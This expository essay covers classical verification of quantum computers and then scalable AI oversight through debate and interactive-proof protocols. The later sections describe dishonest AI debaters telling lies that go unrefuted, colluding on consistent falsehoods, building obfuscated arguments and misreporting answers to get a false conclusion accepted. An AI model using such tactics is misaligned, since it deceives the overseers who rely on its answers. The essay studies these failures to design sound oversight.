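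For each gate, the verifier retrieves the qubits involved from the prover, decodes them, applies the gate, encodes them again with fresh secrets and sends them back. If each stored qubit has one check qubit, the verifier never has to hold more than three qubits at a time.

Aharonov and Vazirani concede that this seems like cheating, since the verifier does all the computing and the prover serves only as memory. A second protocol hides each qubit in an encoding based on low-degree polynomials, with secret signs and shifts. The prover can apply gates to the encoded qubits without knowing the secrets, while the verifier updates its record of the secrets. The verifier now needs its quantum device only to prepare the qubits and to check them when the prover returns them. It still has to trust that device, and it needs a channel for sending qubits to the prover.

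In 2013, Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani removed the verifier's need for qubits by using two entangled devices, which the verifier must keep from communicating. The verifier plays many rounds of the CHSH game with them. Reichardt and colleagues proved that devices that win nearly as often as entanglement allows must share the right entangled pairs and measure them in nearly the prescribed way. The verifier mixes these games with rounds that carry out the computation, and neither device alone can distinguish the two kinds of round. Unlike the provers in MIP\* = RE, these devices need only the power of a quantum computer.

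### Commit first, then answer

When the prover is a single device and the verifier has no qubits, the verifier needs another way to stop the prover from adapting its answers. It uses cryptography, and square roots modulo 55 illustrate how this works.

The verifier sends the number 55, whose factors it knows. The device prepares an equal mixture of all the numbers from 0 to 27, computes their squares modulo 55 in a second set of qubits, and measures only the second set. Suppose it gets 4. The numbers in this range whose square is 4 modulo 55 are 2 and 13, so the first set of qubits is now an equal mixture of 2 and 13. The device sends 4 to the verifier as its commitment.

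The verifier then tosses a coin to choose between two challenges:

- It asks for a root. The device measures its qubits, gets 2 or 13, and sends the result, which the verifier squares.
- It asks the device to apply a Hadamard gate to each qubit before measuring. In binary, 2 is 00010 and 13 is 01101, which differ in the last four places. The paths from 2 and 13 cancel for every string with an odd number of ones in those places, so the device gets a random string with an even number. The verifier can compute both roots from the factors, so it can check this.

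A quantum device can answer either challenge but not both, because the first measurement destroys the mixture that the second one needs. An ordinary computer doesn't have this limit, because anyone can save its state after the commitment, pose one challenge, restore the state and pose the other. If it can answer each challenge, it can therefore produce both answers together, and the cryptography has to make this infeasible.

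For squares, nobody has proved that it is infeasible, since the prover may be able to find a suitable string without knowing the second root. Tests based on factoring therefore replace the second challenge with a longer exchange. The short version works with functions based on learning with errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. For example, if the secrets are a = 3 and b = 5 modulo 101, the equation 10a + 7b = 65 might be given as 10a + 7b = 66. School algebra can solve such equations when they are exact, but nobody knows a fast method when they have small errors and hundreds of unknowns, even for a quantum computer.

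A protocol of this kind is called a proof of quantumness. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) defines it as a protocol that an honest quantum prover almost always passes and every polynomial-time classical prover almost always fails. It is close to a proof of ability, but it shows only that the prover can do something ordinary computers cannot. It does not show whether the prover's answer to some other question is correct.

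### Mahadev's protocol

Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed how a purely classical verifier can check any computation in BQP with a single quantum prover. She built on an earlier result that a prover can encode the whole history of a quantum computation in one state, which a verifier can test by measuring a few random qubits, some directly and some after a Hadamard gate. Mahadev's verifier can't measure qubits, so it has the prover measure them and hides which kind of measurement it chose.

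For each qubit, the verifier picks a function from one of two families. In the first, every output comes from two inputs, one for a qubit value of 0 and one for 1. In the second, every output comes from a single input. The prover can't tell the families apart unless it can solve learning with errors. The prover applies the function to its qubit, measures the output and sends it as a commitment. If the function is from the second family, the output determines the qubit's value, which the verifier reads using a secret key. If it is from the first, the superposition of 0 and 1 remains.

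The verifier then sends a random challenge bit. For one value, the prover must reveal an input that gives the committed output, and the verifier can check that it does. For the other, the prover applies Hadamard gates, measures and reports the results, and the verifier uses its key to decode the result of the measurement it wanted. *Quantum cryptography with classical communication* (2022) explains that if a prover passes, a single fixed state accounts for its results whichever measurements the verifier chose.

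The prover and verifier exchange four messages. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) gives a lying prover's chance of passing as 3/4, plus a negligible amount, so 49 repetitions bring it below one in a million. The soundness is computational, meaning it assumes the prover cannot efficiently solve some underlying problem. That problem must be hard even for quantum computers, which rules out factoring because they can factor efficiently.

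### Small tests on real machines

Checking a quantum computation takes far more quantum hardware than running it alone. The ion-trap experiment in *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022) used an eight-qubit circuit to verify a one-qubit computation.

*Interactive Protocols for Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2021; journal publication 2023) reports proofs of quantumness based on both learning with errors and factoring. The device was a chain of 15 ions. To make its commitment, it must measure some ions while preserving the mixture in the others, but light scattered by the measured ions can ruin that mixture. The experimenters therefore split the chain into two or three segments, moved them apart for the measurement and rejoined them. This showed that a real device can run such an interactive protocol. But an ordinary computer can immediately solve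 any puzzle that fits on 15 qubits, so passing the test gave no evidence that the device could outperform one. Hangleiter estimates that a test large enough to exclude ordinary computers would need resources comparable to those for factoring.

In a game called complement sampling, the limit on a classical player's chance of winning doesn't depend on assuming that any problem is hard to solve. A referee secretly divides all strings of n bits into two equal groups, A and B. The player receives a sample from A, which is a single string for a classical player, and must return a string from B. With four strings in total, two of the three the player hasn't seen are in B, so a guess succeeds with probability 2/3. With 55-bit strings, the best chance exceeds 1/2 by only about 1 in 10^17.

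A quantum player receives an equal mixture of all the strings in A. If A contains the first and third of four strings, the amplitudes are 0.71, 0, 0.71 and 0. Subtracting each amplitude from twice their average gives 0, 0.71, 0 and 0.71, which is an equal mixture of the strings in B. Starr (2026), in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*, reports that Quantinuum's H2 ion-trap machines beat the classical limit in every experiment, at sizes up to 55 qubits.

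The limit holds however fast the classical player computes, because that player gets less information. The game also requires someone to prepare the quantum state and hand it over, which a customer with only ordinary computers cannot do. *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (2025), the paper on the game, therefore calls it only partially device-independent.

### Samples that cost too much to score

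In random circuit sampling, which suits noisy hardware, a quantum computer runs a circuit of randomly chosen gates and returns the strings it measures. In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to do a task that Google expected to take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Classical programs can now match those samples within minutes, but Hangleiter knows of none that has matched the larger experiments that followed, on 56 to 98 qubits. He thinks a classical program could match the 56-qubit experiment from 2021.

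To score the samples, the verifier computes the probability that a perfect machine would return each string, averages these probabilities, multiplies by 2^n and subtracts 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect machine scores about 1 on a large random circuit. Suppose a perfect machine running a two-qubit circuit would return the four possible strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Guessing gives an average probability of 0.25 and a score of 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A machine that always returned the first string would score 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 without sampling anything, so a high score does not prove that a machine sampled correctly.

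Ordinary computers cannot calculate the probabilities for the largest circuits, so the experimenters estimate the score from smaller or simpler circuits, or by running the circuit backwards and measuring how often the machine returns to its starting state. The estimated scores are about 0.1 per cent for superconducting chips and 10 per cent for ion traps. A low score reduces the computation needed to imitate an experiment but not the computation needed to score it, so Hangleiter expects such experiments to remain easier to imitate than to verify.

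He still argues that they have demonstrated a quantum advantage, because independent estimates agree and the experimenters measured the noise carefully, which is how physicists establish most results. In his informal poll, fewer than half of the field agreed. His argument assumes that nobody is trying to fool the observer, but a customer can't assume that about a seller.

A 2025 experiment by JPMorgan Chase, Quantinuum and partners used this computationally intensive scoring to certify random bits. A client sent random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit ion-trap computer and required answers within seconds, too quickly for any known classical simulation. It then scored a selection of the answers on supercomputers with a combined speed of about 10^18 operations per second, which was feasible only because the client had far longer to compute than the server did. A server that measures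 qubits cannot choose the results, so its strings contain fresh randomness. The team certified 71,313 bits of it, assuming that a cheating server could use only certain strategies.

### What Google meant by "verifiable"

In October 2025 Google claimed the first verifiable quantum advantage, for a quantity that measures how a disturbance spreads. *A simplified version of the quantum OTOC^(2) problem* (King, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The machine runs a random circuit, disturbs a part of the chip far from a chosen qubit and runs the circuit backwards. It then applies a gate to the chosen qubit, repeats the first three steps and measures that qubit. If the circuit is too short for the disturbance to reach the qubit, the steps cancel. In longer circuits, the average result depends on the particular circuit. Google used 65 qubits and 23 layers of two-qubit gates. According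 to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), each circuit took 2.1 hours and would take an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer.

Two perfect quantum computers that sample from the same circuit return different strings, but they agree on an average. Google used "verifiable" to mean that running the calculation again, on its own machine or an equally good one, gives the same answer, according to a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Latest Quantum Experiment Moves from Hype to Proof*. King and colleagues, who work at Google, say this is weaker than a proof an ordinary computer can check. Science News' *Quantum 'echoes' reveal the potential of Google's quantum computer* pointed out that no other quantum computer had confirmed the result when Google announced it.

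A customer without a quantum computer therefore gets no soundness guarantee from it. Repeating the calculation on the same machine would not reveal an error that affects every run, and a second machine helps only if the customer trusts it.

The claim that ordinary computers cannot match Google's quantum computer has not been refuted so far, but the case for it is weaker. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for computing the same kind of quantity when the qubits are arranged in a line. Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, a case the paper leaves open.

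### A certificate that made the task easier

In July 2026, researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to make sampling checkable by building error checks into the circuit. Most of their gates were Clifford gates, a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. This let them directly measure the Clifford circuit's fidelity, which is how close the prepared state is to the intended one on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added T gates, which make simulation hard, only where they would not disturb the checks, and kept only runs in which no check detected an error. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung et al., 2026) reports 1,389 samples from 64 qubits with 314 T gates, and a fidelity of at least 0.349 with 95 per cent confidence. The certificate depends on assumptions about the device's noise, and the customer has to trust that the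 reported measurements took place.

The first announcement described a circuit of 70 qubits in a line, and IBM's research director said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Others soon simulated that circuit in about 159 hours of graphics-processor time. The experimenters then joined the ends of the line to form a ring, which gave the 64-qubit version.

That version's advantage over classical computers lasted until November, when Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, produced the same number of samples on eight graphics processors. This took 864 seconds, against 870 for the quantum computer, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908. They trace the weakness to the checks. Good checks leave few places for T gates, especially early in the circuit, and late T gates make simulation only slightly harder.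 Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues also found that more checks don't always make a circuit easier to simulate, so a better design may avoid the problem.

No experiment has yet passed a test that an ordinary computer can check efficiently but cannot pass itself at that size. Hangleiter hopes to achieve this with about a hundred error-corrected qubits by hiding a secret in a random-looking circuit. For example, the verifier might design the circuit so that one string is unusually likely, then look for that string among the samples. Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a scheme of this kind in 2009, but it turned out that an ordinary computer could extract the secret from the circuit's description.

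### Testing a theory without predicting the result

Physicists usually test a theory by calculating what an experiment should show and comparing that with the result. Aharonov and Vazirani argue that this method fails for large quantum systems, because the calculation would take exponential time. Experiments have confirmed some predictions of quantum theory to one part in 10^12, but only for systems simple enough to calculate. The theory could conceivably fail for more complex systems, and this method would not reveal the failure. Using a quantum computer to make the prediction would assume that quantum theory holds for complex systems, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

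They propose interactive experiments instead, with the physicist as the verifier and the quantum system as the prover. The theory only has to predict that the results of a whole series of experiments will pass a test the physicist can compute, not what the result of any single experiment will be. Shor's algorithm is already an example, because the theory predicts that the factors will multiply to the original number, even though nobody can predict the factors themselves.

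If the system fails, either the experimenter prepared something wrongly or the theory is false, and the test does not show which. If it passes, the conclusion depends on the protocol's assumptions. The 2008 protocol requires physicists to trust quantum mechanics for a few qubits to test it for many. Aharonov and Vazirani also assume that the large system fits the general mathematical framework of quantum theory, even if it is too noisy to compute anything. Mahadev's protocol removes the trusted qubits, but its guarantee covers only provers that obey quantum mechanics and cannot solve learning with errors, so a system governed by some other theory might also pass.

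It is hard to judge how much this matters without a rival theory to test against. Such a theory would have to agree with every experiment so far and still let ordinary computers simulate all physical systems efficiently. Aharonov and Vazirani think it is very difficult to say whether any reasonable theory does both.

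## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

Unlike the customer of a quantum computer, someone who asks an AI system to draft a contract cannot define a correct answer mathematically. A lawyer can read a clause and judge whether it is acceptable, but nobody knows how to write that judgement as a formula. Small details also matter, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

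AI developers are in much the same position as the verifier in an interactive proof. They train a system by rewarding good answers, so someone has to tell which answers are good. Paying experts to read every long contract a system drafts in training would cost far too much, and some work may be too complex for any expert to judge unaided. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such systems "scalable oversight", and interactive proofs were an obvious candidate.

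### Safety written in prime numbers

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes that people use interactive proofs to check the first AI system more capable than themselves, and that each generation of systems then check the next in the same way. In one of the paper's schemes, a fixed set of axioms and rules governs a system's behaviour, and each axiom and rule has its own prime number. A behaviour's number is the product of the primes used to derive it. If the axioms are 2, 3 and 5 and the only rule is 7, a behaviour derived from axioms 2 and 3 by rule 7 has the number 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. A verifier can divide 42 by 3 to confirm that the behaviour depends on axiom 3. A behaviour with the number 143, or 11 × 13, has none of the system's primes as factors, so the scheme treats it as forbidden. The verifier would test behaviours chosen at random.

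This requires writing ethics as a list of axioms, which Carlson concedes nobody can yet do precisely in general. He also notes that behaviour outside the axioms is not necessarily unethical, because the axioms may not cover it. Even with perfect axioms, the arithmetic would only check a description of the system, and somebody would still have to show that the system behaves as described.

### Where the proof of IP = PSPACE fails

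Complexity theorists use an oracle, a black box that every party can query, to model something that people can consult but not write down. Fortnow and Sipser used one in 1988 as evidence against interactive proofs for co-NP. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, no matter which oracle it is.

IP = PSPACE does not relativise, so it may not hold when the verifier has to consult a human judge. Suppose a contract has an optional penalty clause and an optional renewal clause. Let x be 1 if the contract includes the penalty clause and 0 if it doesn't, and define y the same way for the renewal clause. A prover claims that for each choice of x there is a choice of y that makes the judge accept the contract. In Shamir's protocol, the verifier ends by evaluating a polynomial at random numbers, such as x = 7 and y = 3. When the condition was "exactly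 one of x, y is true", the verifier could compute this value from x + y − 2xy. But the judge can only give an opinion on the four possible contracts, where x and y are each 0 or 1, so the verifier cannot ask the judge for the polynomial's value at x = 7 and y = 3.

With two optional clauses, the verifier could ask about all four contracts and work out a polynomial from the answers. There are 2^100 contracts if 100 clauses are optional. A prover with unlimited power could still work out the polynomial, but the verifier could not check the value the prover reported.

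A better protocol cannot solve this problem for every oracle. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false when computations can query certain oracles. If the oracle's answers are random, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1.

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, drew a rule of thumb from this: a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule concerns verifiers that are people, or are as hard to formalise as people, and he allows that non-relativising methods may work where a stronger verifier is available. He would also welcome an application that broke the rule, because such methods are often more powerful. Relativising is not sufficient for relevance, because an oracle models the limits of human judgement but not those of the machines. Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid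 Debate*, have since found single-prover protocols for some computations that consult an oracle.

### Two provers who want opposite verdicts

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system said the most true and useful things. One system wins exactly when the other loses. If one system defends an answer and the other attacks it, the first is called the claimant and the second the critic.

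Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The claimant recommends Bali. The critic objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the claimant replies that an express service takes two weeks. If the critic has no answer, the judge only has to check one fact about the passport office, not compare Bali with everywhere else. The claimant is in effect claiming that there is a destination such that, for every objection, there is a reply the judge accepts. The claimant makes the "there is" moves and the critic makes the "for all" moves, as in the game that a quantified formula describes.

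Every problem in PSPACE translates into such a game with a polynomial number of moves. At the end, the judge evaluates the formula on the debaters' moves, which are ordinary zeros and ones, so if the formula refers to an oracle, the judge can query it. Conversely, a computer with a polynomial amount of memory and the same oracle can determine the winner by playing through all the possible games. Two competing provers can therefore settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and this remains true with any oracle. Irving and colleagues write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

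The proof follows almost directly from the definition of PSPACE, and complexity theorists had studied such games under another name since 1981. Their use in training AI systems was new. People who answer questions themselves can supervise training only on problems in P. Judging a single system's answers extends this to NP, and each further turn of debate adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because they do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

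### Three steps to a single clause

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can settle how many primes there are in a long range. The same method works for counting human judgements. Suppose a judge who read all eight clauses of a contract would find four clear (2, 3, 5 and 8). The claimant says five are clear.

1. The claimant says that two of clauses 1 to 4 are clear, and three of clauses 5 to 8. The critic disputes the figure for clauses 5 to 8.
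2. The claimant says that one of clauses 5 and 6 is clear, and both of clauses 7 and 8. The critic disputes the figure for clauses 7 and 8.
3. The claimant says that clause 7 is clear and that clause 8 is clear. The critic disputes clause 7.

The judge reads clause 7, finds it unclear and rules for the critic. The judge's only other task is to check that each pair of figures adds up to the figure the critic disputed. If the claimant had said four, it could have given true figures at every step, and the critic would have ended up disputing a true statement about one clause.

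A judge could easily read eight clauses without a debate, but with a million clauses, the debate would take only 20 halving steps and the judge would still read just one clause. Shamir's protocol needs polynomials because a verifier that picks halves at random would almost never reach the false statement. Debate works with a human judge because a critic that knows which half is false picks it every time.

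### Questioning copies that cannot hear each other

Two provers in separate rooms can establish any true claim in NEXP, but the proof of this also uses polynomials and fails with some oracles. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination, a form of debate that reaches NEXP with any oracle. The judge and the debaters can question copies of either debater that have not seen the rest of the conversation.

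Suppose the claimant says it has an acceptable seating plan for 2^100 guests. Each copy hears the name of one guest and answers with a table, so the answers describe one fixed plan, as with the isolated planners. If no acceptable plan exists, this plan puts at least one feuding pair at the same table. The critic finds and names such a pair. The judge asks two new copies, one for each guest, where the guests sit, and checks that the guests are feuding.

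The isolated planners needed polynomials because the host could only pick guests at random. In a debate, the critic tells the judge which pair of guests to check, so polynomials are unnecessary. To isolate a language model, the judge only has to remove the earlier messages from the model's input.

Irving compares the provers that are enough for each class with and without an oracle:

| Class | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
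|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two such provers who share entanglement | Two competing provers who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

He calls the last row silly, because no computer has unlimited storage. The right-hand column also requires a stronger assumption, that at least one debater does its best to expose the other. With two isolated provers, the verifier will usually catch them even if both are lying.

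### Debaters with limited computing power

The honest debaters in these protocols have unlimited computing power. To dispute a claim about a computation of 2^100 steps, the critic must know what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, and no real AI system could work that out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater does little more work than the computation takes, and still beats an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly efficient debate, after the doubly efficient proofs for a single prover.

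In the simplest version, the claimant writes out the whole computation, including every human judgement it relies on. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The judge repeats the step if it is a calculation, while a person makes the judgement if it is a human one. Checking takes the same number of human judgements however long the computation is, so a thousand-page contract needs no more than a single page does.

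People often disagree, so the protocol also has to work when judgements are probabilistic. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any with clear methodological flaws. The claimant excludes one study and predicts that three in four people would call it flawed. If the critic disputes this, the question goes to a group of people, and the claimant wins if about three quarters of them call the study flawed.

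If the critic does not dispute the stated probability, the protocol uses it to draw a definite answer at random, because the review needs one to continue. Neither debater may control the draw, because a dishonest claimant who did could choose a long series of outcomes that are each plausible but almost never occur together. Each debater therefore picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part. The result is random as long as at least one debater picked at random. If the stated probability of a flaw is 0.75 and the debaters pick 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed.

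Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a given final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², not with the length of the computation. Even if K is 1, the published protocol still needs about 20 million judgements on the disputed question, because it compares the claimant's probability with people's answers to within 1 part in 600. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised in Lean uses different constants.

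The larger limitation of doubly efficient debate is that the claimant has to write out a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The claimant would have to document why every piece of the code works. In a debate of the 2018 kind, the critic might instead say that one function returns a wrong value. The claimant traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a library. The claimant cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed, so the judge only has to check which version is installed.

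### A flaw that neither side can find

This way of zooming in assumes that the critic knows where to object. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but neither can factor it. The claimant says it is prime anyway. Any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the claimant divides that interval into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor.

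One of these ten statements is false, but the critic does not know which. If it guesses, the claimant divides the range it picks into ten smaller ones, and this repeats for about 300 rounds. The critic reaches the factor only if it guesses correctly every time, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^300. The claimant does not know where the factor is either, but it can easily write down the ranges without knowing.

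Barnes described this problem in 2020, and researchers call such arguments obfuscated. They do not contradict DEBATE = PSPACE, because a critic with unlimited power would factor the number. But when both debaters have limited power, a liar can do a little work to make an obfuscated argument and leave its honest opponent with an intractable problem. The judge cannot take the critic's word that the argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the primality test, but most disputed questions have no such test. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

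### Estimating instead of pointing

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, the critic becomes an estimator, which states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of looking for the flaw. The claimant then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If the claimant is right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error, and the estimator loses the same amount. A human judges the last subclaim.

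In the example with the ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. It can then reject the claim that the number is prime while giving each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. A claimant that doesn't know where the factor is will probably pick a range that contains none. The estimate of 90 per cent is then only 10 percentage points too low, and if the claimant uses the same trick in the next round, the error there is about one point. A claimant that cannot find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always use a limited amount of extra computation to produce estimates that the claimant cannot tell from the truth, on average over the questions.

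But a dishonest estimator can treat a sound argument the same way. If the number is prime, the estimator can still say that exactly one range contains a factor, and each of its estimates is again wrong by only 10 points. The protocol raises the rewards from round to round to compensate, but it guarantees an honest claimant success only if the claimant's argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. If the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, ρ is 10 for ten subclaims and 1,000 for a thousand. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 60 studies found a drug effective, and 40 of them did. To remove the majority, the estimator has to discredit ten of the 40. If it spreads the errors evenly, it has to give each of the 40 a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so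 ρ is 4. With 400 out of 600 studies, ρ would still be 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument made of many imprecise human judgements should not depend on every one of them. In their software example, the claimant would have to supply enough overlapping tests to show that the program probably works, even if no single test is conclusive. But a mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong, so its natural division into steps is unstable. The protocol rejects a claimant that has only unstable arguments, even if they are sound, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

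The guarantees also weaken quickly. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, an honest claimant is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4,096. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^54 for the 60 studies. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

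### Picking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The claimant states which subclaims are true. The critic can then show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the critic calculates a probability for each subclaim from the form of the argument and uses these probabilities to pick one at random for further debate.

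Suppose the claimant says that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug. If the conclusion that most of them support it is false, at most 30 do, so the claimant has misreported at least ten of the 40. A critic that picks one of the 40 at random has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false subclaim, without knowing which ones are false. If the claimant says that only 31 studies support the drug, a single error would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 31. The claimant then loses for relying on such a sensitive argument.

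If the claim about each study rests on 60 further pieces of evidence in the same way, and so on for five levels, the critic ends at a false statement with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 runs, each ending in one human judgement, are then enough to expose a false claim with 99 per cent probability, although the argument contains about 778 million statements at its lowest level.

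In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. The guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator has to adapt its strategy to the claimant's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on a given argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, because the critic and the judge together need to consult that judgement on the order of ρ^d times, where d is the number of levels. Further progress would therefore require some knowledge of how human judgements relate to one another.

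### How little the judge has to read

The judge's time may be the scarcest resource in a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the number of bits the judge reads from the record. Suppose the answer to a question is the output of a circuit with a billion simple gates. The claimant writes down the value of every gate, and the critic gives the number of one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads this 30-bit number and three more bits for the values of the gate and its inputs, so 33 bits are enough.

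The same idea works for every problem in PSPACE. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The claimant then writes out the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and the critic points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and no protocol can do fundamentally better when the answer depends on the whole input. This measure does not include the debaters' work, which is again unlimited, or how hard a person would find it to judge the disputed point.

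A judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can referee debates on any problem in P, with as small a chance of error as desired, as Gezer (2026) proved in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*. The debaters describe a computation step by step, and the judge secretly chooses one small part of each description to check.

### Why a debater would tell the truth

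In an interactive proof, soundness holds against every possible prover. A debate protects the judge only if one debater argues for the truth and is skilled enough to defend it. The judge has no protection if both debaters support the same falsehood, or if one asserts a falsehood that the other overlooks.

Irving and colleagues reply that training rewards the truth. Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. If a debater lies, its opponent can win by exposing the lie. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think experiments need to test in each setting. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute, so they suggest having a model debate itself, much as some programs learned Go by playing against themselves. This makes the debaters equally able, but they may also overlook the same errors.

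"AI safety via debate" bases its argument on the best possible play, which training only approximates. It describes a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would not help, because the judge cannot independently recognise it and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. The judge may also be biased. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a critic with a few short statements may not change their minds.

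According to the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, developers could tell whether training had succeeded from the claimant's average reward, since a claimant that cannot support its answers should earn less than a known amount. This holds only if the estimator has learned to play well, because a dishonest claimant could earn just as much against a weak estimator.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can often choose what else they convey, because more than one argument would win.

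### Experiments with people and models

In the first experiment, from 2018, the judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two programs could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits from random pixels, and 88.9 per cent after a debate in which the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent, which fits the theory that a commitment makes lies easier to expose. The programs searched for their best moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the rules of the debate, not whether training would produce honest debaters.

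Irving and colleagues also played a version with people, in which two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could see only one pixel for each player. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but the games were informal, and they left proper experiments for later.

Experiments published in 2023 and 2024 used language models in set-ups inspired by the theory. Li and colleagues describe the results as some evidence that debate helps certain limited model judges check other models' output more accurately. The experiments fall far short of testing the theorems, which assume optimal play and, in the later protocols, stable arguments. Li and colleagues also cite large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in 2025 that used a similar arrangement, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism.

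## A single AI prover checked by samples of human judgement

Debate relies on one of the two systems arguing for the truth, but a developer who distrusts one AI system has little reason to trust a second one trained in the same way. Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether a single untrusted prover can be enough when the computation consults an oracle, such as a person or a database. The prover and the verifier can both question the oracle, but the verifier can ask far fewer questions than the computation does.

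### When every answer matters

Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can spare the verifier most of the work for every computation that consults an oracle. This is true even if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power.

Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are, and a person has to judge each clause. A prover can get a bad contract accepted by lying about a single clause. A verifier that checks 60 clauses at random has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding the lie, and it would have to check 5,000 to find it half the time. The other answers give no hint of where the lie is, because the proof uses an oracle whose answers are random and unrelated to each other.

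The verifier could not check the claim about the 1988 black box because the claim concerned exponentially many answers. Here the verifier could ask all 10,000 questions itself, but that would make the prover unnecessary.

### Sixty questions out of ten thousand

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computations to ε-robust ones. A computation is ε-robust if changing any of the oracle's answers, up to a fraction ε of them, leaves the output the same.

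Suppose an AI system reports that most of 10,000 complaints against a company are justified, but a person who read them all would find only 4,400 justified. Changing 500 of the answers (5 per cent) would raise that number to at most 4,900, still a minority. The computation is therefore robust for ε = 5 per cent, and the system has to give more than 500 false answers to support its report. In this example it needs at least 601.

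If the verifier picks 60 complaints at random and asks a person about each, every pick has at least a 5 per cent chance of exposing a false answer. The chance that all 60 miss is at most 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. With 180 questions it is below 1 in 10,000. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of complaints, so 60 questions give the same bound for a million complaints.

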